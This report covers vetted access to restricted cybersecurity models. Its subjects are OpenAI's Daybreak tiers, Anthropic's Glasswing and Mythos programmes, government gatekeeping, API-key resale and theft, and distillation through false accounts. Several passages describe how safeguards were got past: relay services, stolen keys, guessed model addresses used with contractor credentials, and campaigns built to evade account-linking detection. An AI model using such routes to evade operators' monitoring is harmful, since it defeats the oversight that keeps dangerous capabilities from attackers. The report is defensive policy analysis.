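Apple revoked Facebook's certificate on 30 January and Google's the next day. The revocations stopped the research apps and every other iPhone app that depended on the same certificates. Facebook's employees lost test versions of Facebook and Instagram, along with apps for transport and the lunch menu. Google's staff lost test versions of products such as Maps, along with their own transport and café apps. Apple restored both companies' access within about two days.

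Apple's revocations were fast and effective, but they came after a news report, and Facebook's programme had been running since 2016. They also disrupted the work of thousands of employees who had nothing to do with the research apps. Apple could tolerate disrupting Facebook for a day, but an operator that can only revoke all of a customer's access at once may hesitate to do so when the customer is important.

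Apple now requires applicants to the programme to have at least 100 employees and a need that its other distribution methods don't meet. They must also pass an interview, accept continuing evaluation and have systems to keep their apps within the organisation. Facebook and Google would easily have met the size requirement, so for companies like them the continuing evaluation matters much more than the entry requirements.

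### How an exception outlives its reason

The Facebook case shows most clearly how this kind of access goes wrong:

1. **Someone grants an exception for a business reason.** A partner needs time to rewrite an app, or Facebook wants to test a feature. The reason may be perfectly good, and the person who grants the exception may have a commercial relationship to protect.
2. **The reason lapses.** The test ends, or the research app becomes a commercial one. The software still grants access because nothing in it depends on the reason.
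3. **Nobody has the job of removing it.** The partner has no incentive to ask, and the employee who set up the test may have moved to another team. Users can't complain about an exception they don't know exists.
4. **The only check is the holder's promise.** Facebook accepted ticked boxes and, later, certificates of deletion. A dishonest holder can sign these as easily as an honest one.

Apple's case differs because Facebook and Google still needed their certificates for the original purpose, which was to run internal apps. They had also used the certificates for a purpose Apple had not approved. An expiry date would not have prevented this unless somebody had examined the apps before renewing the certificates.

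Expiry dates help with forgotten access because they end it even if nobody acts. Facebook adopted a version of this in April 2018, when Schroepfer announced that developers would lose the ability to request a person's data if that person appeared not to have used their app for three months. If Facebook had put a similar limit on its test access in 2015, that access would have ended automatically.

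### What carries over to AI platforms

AI companies already grant exceptions for business reasons. Anthropic's temporary zero-retention exception for its Fable models resembles the extra time that Facebook gave developers. The reason for the exception will end when Anthropic's new monitoring scheme is ready, and someone will then have to end each customer's exception, even for customers who want to keep it. Vetted access to a restricted model has a similar weakness if the operator checks the customer's purpose only once, because a security company can later change its business, as Kogan did.

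Commercial pressure may also make an AI company slow to cut off a customer that spends millions of dollars a month, so its sales staff should not decide whether that customer keeps its access. Apple's experience is also a reason for operators to be able to block a single end user, as OpenAI sometimes can, instead of a whole organisation.

The 290-to-1 ratio does not carry over directly to AI platforms. A developer who calls a model through an API gets answers to its own requests, and no setting like the one in the old Graph API gives it the conversations of its users' friends. People who never agreed to anything can still appear in the data, like the patient in the hospital letter, but in that case the customer sends their information to the operator.

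The operator of an AI model also has a better chance than Facebook or Apple had of noticing misuse while it is happening. Facebook could not see what a developer did with a profile after handing it over, and Apple did not run the apps that companies signed with their certificates. The operator of an AI model processes every request and can refuse the next one, although zero data retention makes it harder to connect one request with another. The operator loses this advantage if it gives a customer a copy of the model weights. If it later wants the copy destroyed, it may have to settle for a certificate of deletion, as Facebook did.

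## Vetted access to restricted models

Under vetted access, a customer who passes checks on identity and purpose can use a restricted model, or a model with reduced refusals. The operator of an AI model can answer the same request differently for different customers because it processes every request. For example, a bank's security team might ask a model to turn a known flaw in a login server into a working attack, to find out whether the flaw needs fixing immediately. A thief could send an identical prompt in order to break into the bank. With a single rule for everybody, the operator must either refuse the bank or help the thief, so OpenAI and Anthropic now also consider the account behind the prompt.

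The problem became urgent when models got much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises for hackers, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The companies tightened their safeguards, which affected honest users too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described defenders facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models "block most cyber work" and that it was still trying to reduce false alarms in ordinary secure coding.

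A model can also be stricter with some accounts than with others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Structured access

These programmes follow an earlier idea, "structured access", which the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed in 2022. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises it as offering a model's capabilities through an interface the developer controls, so that the developer can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and withdraw access.

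Toh and Jain propose a general scheme with three tiers. Anyone could use the weakest systems, even anonymously, for learning. Systems for research and development would require more identification as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, under full logging. An assessor rates each system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the stakes of the field it works in (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

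*T* = max{*T*(*C*), *T*(*A*), *T*(*D*), *T*(*S*)}

A moderately capable research model would be in Tier 2. If its developer lets it run for days with authority over outside accounts, its autonomy rating could rise to 3, and the whole system would move to Tier 3. Declaring an educational purpose can't lower the tier.

Read literally, the scheme is stricter than current practice. It would put a frontier model in Tier 3 based on capability alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic sell frontier models to the public and rely on safeguards to stop dangerous requests. Toh and Jain also want an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify the tiers, whereas each company now decides for itself.

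### What Daybreak unlocks

OpenAI has documented its programme in the most detail. It began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. By April, OpenAI was extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Since 10 August it has had two tiers above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and for advanced vulnerability research.

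The table follows OpenAI's help page. Sol, Terra, Luna and Astra are general models, while the Cyber models have extra training for security work.

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
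| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

The exception in the second row could surprise an administrator. Suppose a company has Red approval and its administrator gives a trainee only Blue, expecting Astra to keep its standard safeguards. The trainee can still get reduced refusals on Astra because the organisation's approval also counts. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI requires Red approval for the request itself.

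Blue and Red address different causes of refusal. A separate screening system can block a request before the model answers it, or the model itself can refuse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the screening for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was trained to refuse less often. OpenAI measured how often each setup completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%.

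Blue made almost no difference for the most dangerous requests. It helps with routine defensive work that the screening system used to block by mistake. The 95% figure, from OpenAI's own test, measures willingness, and the ordinary model did better on some tests of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Cyber at finding and writing up vulnerabilities, apparently because Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports.

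GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is considerably more capable. According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. OpenAI rates its hacking ability "critical", which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) defines as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This helps explain why approval for Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber.

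### Who can apply and who can switch it on

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, though a few have Red as an exception. Applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. They must also prove their identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this involves a government ID, further checks through the verification company Persona, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

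After that, individuals must protect the account with a hardware security key, a small device that they plug in or tap to log in. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 and later gave existing users until 1 October. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, because OpenAI wants the secret to stay on the physical key, where nobody can copy or synchronise it. OpenAI also asks for proof of the key's model during registration. Users who remove the protection can lose their approval. To get it back, they must verify their identity again and go through another review.

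The ID check links a real person to the account when they apply, and the hardware key makes it more likely that the same person is logging in six months later. Without the key, verified accounts would remain attractive to password thieves.

Organisations apply through an administrator and can get Blue, Red or both. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access. This policy sensibly differs from its rate limits, which depend mainly on spending.

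Every Daybreak control is off by default, so approval alone changes nothing for an organisation's staff. For people who log in to ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a workspace owner turns the control on for particular roles. Codex users must then also switch it on before making a request. For the API, an organisation owner turns it on for each project, and each request must also specify it. Someone who uses the model for ordinary programming therefore keeps the standard safeguards unless they choose otherwise.

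A project owner can't enable Daybreak, even in their own project. OpenAI doesn't explain this rule in its help pages, but the likely reason is that it approved the whole organisation, so someone responsible for all of it should decide where the approval applies. Otherwise, any project owner could reduce refusals in their project and share that access with everyone who has a key. The organisation owner can still do both, so the rule limits how many people have this power but doesn't split it between two people.

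OpenAI also excludes each organisation's default project. It doesn't explain this either, but a default project can easily accumulate keys that nobody assigned elsewhere, perhaps including one that runs a public app. Customers must keep Daybreak out of public apps. They may not resell it, build it into a product or pass outsiders' requests through it. Firms that want to serve their own customers with these models must join a separate OpenAI partner programme, in which OpenAI's engineers help build the safeguards.

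### From application to answer

A regional power company's security team might need Red to find out whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in its remote-login software. The company's organisation owner would first contact its OpenAI account representative. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the next steps. An administrator fills in a form about the company and the planned work. Persona may then email the company to check that the business is genuine. OpenAI then does its own checks. It considers the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

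If OpenAI approves, it confirms which users, models and accounts the approval covers. The owner then requires staff to log in through the company's own identity system (single sign-on) and creates a project for internal security work. Finally, the owner enables Red in that project's settings, which takes about 15 minutes to take effect.

An engineer can now write a program that uses a key from the project. Her request names GPT-5.6 Cyber as the model and sets another field to Red. That field doesn't select the model, and access to the model must be granted separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the company would need the extra approval, and by default her request would have to come from a network address on a list agreed beforehand. This would block a thief who copied her key and used it from home. A project with zero data retention would generally also need Private Safety Processing, the monitoring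 scheme that keeps flagged records in the customer's storage.

She may still get no answer. OpenAI warns that its screening can block or slow an approved customer's request, or send it to a different model, and that the model can still decline. If the request goes through, she gets a demonstration of the attack or evidence that it doesn't work, and her team can decide how urgently to install the fix. A small town's utility that buys security services from the power company can't benefit from this access, because OpenAI counts services offered to other organizations as outside use.

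### An error in the checks

OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity verification for individual Blue users. It fixed the fault, removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again. It apologised for the disruption and said it would review each application under its current rules, but it didn't promise to restore anyone's access.

OpenAI's notice doesn't specify the fault or the number of accounts. The demand for new checks suggests that some people had received access without properly passing the old ones, though they may not have misused it. OpenAI at least seems to have known which accounts should lose access, whereas Facebook took about three years to find the companies that still had access left over from a test. But OpenAI's mistake also hurt honest researchers, and its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind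 it.

### Project Glasswing and its successors

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security holes in a short time. The first 50 or so partners were mostly US companies and included Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, some of which ran power, water or health services. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also among the new participants, according to a report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

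Anthropic explained that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them. Yet Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for vetted defenders. Anthropic had presumably not solved the problem in a week. It seems to have settled for strong but imprecise safeguards, blocking most security work in Fable and directing defenders to Mythos.

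Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its less capable models for approved organisations. On 6 October it launched an expanded version with three tiers. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) names them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access and reports that the new programme absorbed Glasswing. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1. Approved organisations can now also use Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

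The two companies now have similar systems, but they started differently. OpenAI began with an identity check that many people could take and later added stricter tiers, whereas Anthropic began with a list of partners and later opened applications. Their data retention policies differ more. OpenAI decides on zero data retention separately from Daybreak. According to claudenews's *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (2026), Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to accept retention so that it can monitor misuse, with exceptions for certain customers and models. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for a model without its filters.

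Google also appears to restrict access to a cybersecurity model of its own. Enterprise DNA mentions the restriction but gives no details of the checks.

### The US government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government also began deciding who could use these models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) traces the events. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them. They returned on 1 July.

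Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported on 22 June that OpenAI had released a more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted companies and researchers while its competitor Anthropic was still "in limbo". Four days later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced the company's next models as a limited preview, with general release to follow. Lawfare attributes that limit to a government request.

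The government had access to Mythos, and PYMNTS noted a report that the White House was encouraging banks to use the model to look for weaknesses. So a bank could follow the White House's advice, pass Anthropic's checks and still depend on a decision by the Commerce Department.

Lawfare's phrase "de facto licensing" seems fair for June and July. Under a formal licensing law, a company would at least know what it had to prove and where it could appeal. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

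### Does identity predict intent?

OpenAI makes the basic case for vetting in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*. It says that powerful models multiply what defenders can do, and that asking applicants for identification and a professional purpose reduces the risk of giving those models to the wrong people. It adds that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

Many criminals could pass a passport check, because it only confirms a person's name. Identification probably works better as a deterrent than as a way to screen out criminals, since people who have given OpenAI their real names know that investigators could trace an attack to them. It will deter a careless amateur more than a foreign intelligence service with a convincing front company.

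Some invented numbers help here. Suppose 5,000 people apply, of whom 50 plan to misuse the model. The checks stop 90% of those 50 and wrongly reject 5% of the honest applicants. That leaves five dangerous users among roughly 4,700 approved ones:

5 ÷ (5 + 0.95 × 4,950) ≈ 0.1%

Vetting reduces the share of dangerous users from 1% to about 0.1%, but it also turns away almost 250 honest defenders. Whether it is acceptable to admit the remaining five dangerous users depends on the model. They would gain little from Blue if GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.0% completion rate is indicative. Red could give them a model that completed 95% of the same requests, which is a good reason to keep individual applicants out of Red.

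Operators can also learn about intent from approved users' requests. Continued monitoring is therefore at least as important as the entry check, so Anthropic's retention requirement is reasonable even though customers may dislike it.

### Do organisations supervise their members?

OpenAI reserves Red for organisations, presumably because it assumes that employers will watch their staff. This assumption has some merit because an employer knows which systems it owns and can dismiss a person who attacks someone else's network. With single sign-on, it can also end that person's logins by closing one account.

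OpenAI usually doesn't know whether a customer owns a target or has permission to test it. When a power company's engineer asks for an exploit, OpenAI relies on the company's promise that it does. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training should help keep the model on target, but it won't help if a researcher dishonestly includes systems they have no permission to test.

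Customers also supervise programs less effectively than they supervise people. Single sign-on protects a login page, but a program can use an API key without going through that page. The list of approved network addresses closes much of that gap, but OpenAI requires it by default only for GPT-6 Cyber. A stolen key for GPT-5.6 Cyber may therefore be more useful to a thief than one for GPT-6 Cyber, unless the customer has added its own restrictions.

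A company's reputation also doesn't guarantee its conduct. Facebook and Google were the kind of established companies Apple wanted in its enterprise programme, and both misused their certificates. Outsiders have also used Mythos without permission, and a later section covers this with other cases of borrowed access.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Defenders have found many vulnerabilities with restricted models. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed the flaw. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported them.

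But a list of flaws protects nobody until they are fixed, as claudenews argues in response to Anthropic's count of 129,000 verified findings by Glasswing partners. Anthropic's own assessment supports this objection. When it launched a broader security effort on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it, while an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw.

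Any assessment of vetted access should consider what would happen without it. Attackers will eventually get capable models anyway because, as Toh and Jain concede, weights leak and some developers will publish theirs, so vetting can only give defenders a head start. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that this was Glasswing's stated aim. The value of the head start depends on how many serious flaws defenders fix before attackers have comparable tools, which counts of discovered flaws measure poorly. On present evidence, defenders have probably benefited, but it isn't clear by how much.

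### Small defenders

The organisations with the least protection often find it hardest to qualify. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no company through which to apply for Red. A rural hospital may have no security team. Larger firms had a head start of two months or more on Mythos, and their size also helps them pass a test such as OpenAI's, which considers what the applicant can contribute to cybersecurity generally.

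OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers critical infrastructure operators, charities and maintainers of open-source software subsidised access, but doesn't guarantee eligibility or funding. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. In October, Anthropic also began offering open-source projects free, regular scans with its strongest models and sending engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure.

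The free scans may be the best of these answers because a maintainer receives findings and proposed patches without needing an account that can use a restricted model, and Anthropic doesn't have to judge the maintainer's intentions so closely. The maintainer still needs time to check the patches, and model credits don't provide that time.

### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised a different objection. Security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A firm that gets GPT-6 Cyber months before its rivals can find more flaws and win those rivals' customers, so OpenAI's approval has commercial value that has little to do with safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own security tools, so they have an interest in which outside firms succeed.

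The companies' main defence is that they are widening access. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and OpenAI has promised GPT-6 Cyber to the Daybreak Red members that still lack it. Wider access limits how long a favoured firm keeps its advantage from one model, but the companies choose who gets early access again when they release a stronger one.

Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier models concentrates capability among fewer people. Under their proposal, an independent body would decide who gets access, instead of companies with products to sell. A government department might not do better than the companies, judging by the secrecy of the US framework. Researchers rejected by OpenAI's checks currently can't find out why. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their grounds for refusal and let someone outside their sales and product teams hear appeals,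 without waiting for an outside decision-maker.

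## False accounts, resold access and borrowed credentials

Vetting only works on people who apply in their own name. Someone whom OpenAI or Anthropic would reject, or who lives in a country they don't serve, might instead open many accounts under false identities, buy access from a reseller, steal an API key, or borrow the login of a supplier with legitimate access. These methods overlap because resellers need a steady supply of accounts and keys.

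### The market for resold access

In an office building in Beijing, about six tenants sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT, whose makers ban their use in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan. They forward each customer's request through an account registered abroad, so the AI company sees only a request from that account. People in the trade call the service a relay or "transfer station".

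*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found that the ten cheapest relays charged 94% to 98% less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $60. No reseller paying the official price could charge so little, so the supply probably includes stolen keys, free trial credit claimed through many accounts, and flat-price subscriptions shared among many people.

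Some sellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access but sent the requests to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' own Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Estimates of the market's size are poor. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) gives the figure as 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary.

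A relay's operator can read everything that passes through it, so the AI company's privacy terms don't protect the buyer. Some operators save the conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such conversations and trained models on them, and its competitor MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations itself.

Resold access also helps attackers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency didn't estimate how many attackers used each. An attacker who loses a reseller can switch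 to an open model, which needs no account, so closing resellers would probably reduce these attacks less than the quotation might suggest.

### Stolen keys

A criminal who steals an API key can sell it or use the model for free, and the activity appears under the owner's name, which helps hide the criminal. Anthropic found that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One affiliate had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys that developers had left in them.

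A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic says that the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and that the attackers never breached its own. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's security, but a customer who left a key in a public file may be billed for the attacker's use and be the first person investigators contact.

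### The Mythos incident of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to be available only to its chosen partners. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, while other reports say about 50. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and one unnamed person, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

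The forum was a Discord group that looks for unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had legitimate access to some of its systems. The group still had to find Mythos, so it guessed the model's online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models.

The naming pattern came from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Security Magazine linked that breach to malicious code that a hacking group called TeamPCP had inserted into LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken the data, reportedly four terabytes. The stolen information could only have told the unauthorized users where to look, and they also needed the contractor's access to use the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude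 Mythos* nevertheless says that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor".

The group said that it used Mythos regularly but only for simple tasks such as building websites, and that it avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access but can't show what else its members did with the model.

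Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's systems. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of activity beyond the supplier's systems or of any effect on Anthropic's own systems.

The April reports did not establish which supplier was involved, exactly how many people used the model, or whether they had reached other unreleased models. It is also unclear when Anthropic found out, so the headline *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed* goes beyond the evidence. The two weeks run from the group's first use to Bloomberg's report.

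David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose 2,000 people can use a model and each has a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

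But this leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so a count of the partners' staff would not have included the person responsible. Lindner also said China must already have breached the model, but he inferred this from the Discord group's success and offered no direct evidence.

If the reports are right, the contractor's credentials worked on Mythos as soon as the group had the address. That would mean Anthropic was relying partly on the address being hard to guess, which is weak protection for a model it considered too dangerous to release. Under least privilege, the supplier's systems would have accepted requests only for the models its current work required, so a correct guess would have produced an error message.

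Criminals have tried to reach restricted models through suppliers too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, previously known for attacking hotel-booking platforms, that tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's API keys. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes and that all of them failed.

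### Copying models through false accounts

AI companies often train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. It makes models cheaper to run, and a company can use it freely on its own models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using it to copy Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 false accounts:

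- **MiniMax**: over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools.
- **Moonshot**: over 3.4 million, on a wider range of skills.
- **DeepSeek**: over 150,000, including requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying while it was still happening. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

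None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) objected that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit. This is a fair point about consistency, but it does not affect whether the accounts were false.

The copying apparently increased after February, though better detection may explain part of the increase. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It had counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

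According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model exposed live passwords from several major Chinese companies to Anthropic this way. The engineer could not have known that Anthropic was receiving the data.

Other AI companies have reported similar copying. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025 and that Google published a report tracking such attempts in 2026. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and listed Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the copied models. They said one of the six, Z.AI, had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 alone.

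Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls. Outsiders can't inspect most of its evidence. The US agencies agree with its account, which makes it more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from the AI companies. The numbers of accounts and exchanges are probably the most reliable part, since Anthropic can count them directly. It is harder to tell how much the copying improved any particular Chinese model.

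### How operators find linked accounts

A large campaign can look ordinary when an operator examines one account at a time. The table divides some of Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts and days.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
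| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Z.AI, extracting Claude's reasoning in June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | About 860 |

A programmer could easily send 26 requests in a day. A limit on each account's volume might have caught Alibaba's busiest day, but it would have missed Moonshot's forwarding unless it was low enough to block many honest users too. Operators therefore look for signs that accounts are connected.

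Anthropic noticed that the accounts DeepSeek used shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. An operator can also check whether accounts log in from the same device or network. Someone had used one reseller's account to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. That account had logged in through the same network addresses as a group of banned accounts.

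Careful fraudsters avoid linking their accounts by giving each one its own payment card, email address and home internet connection. Operators that block accounts for sharing such details can also block a university laboratory that pays for several accounts with one card, or strangers who use the same privacy service.

A single request for expert data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. One relay network mixed such requests with those of ordinary customers across more than 20,000 accounts to hide the pattern. Moonshot's use of several account types also made its campaign harder to recognise. Legitimate use can look coordinated too, such as when a class of students all paste in the same exercise or separate businesses use the same popular prompt template.

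The content of requests can also help identify dangerous users. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that the highest-risk attackers asked about different hacking techniques than other attackers did, but that their choice of product did not indicate risk. It expects this difference in techniques to fade as more attackers use AI for advanced techniques. Anthropic also found a platform that used a service with zero data retention to hide biologists' prompts.

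**Volume and stated purpose.** The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing an account's use with its subscription, and watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. Several people are probably sharing a personal subscription that runs at full capacity day and night. But a start-up may behave similarly in the week it launches a product, and a thief using a large company's key may not stand out at all.

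**Region.** Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Blocking Chinese network addresses stops only people who connect directly, and most of the accounts in Moonshot's forwarding network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Other operators have different rules. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that OpenAI and Google lawfully supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI replied that it bars direct access from China but lets some companies with Chinese ownership use its services from permitted countries.

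A regional block can also lock out a travelling customer, and by design it excludes many people with harmless purposes. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

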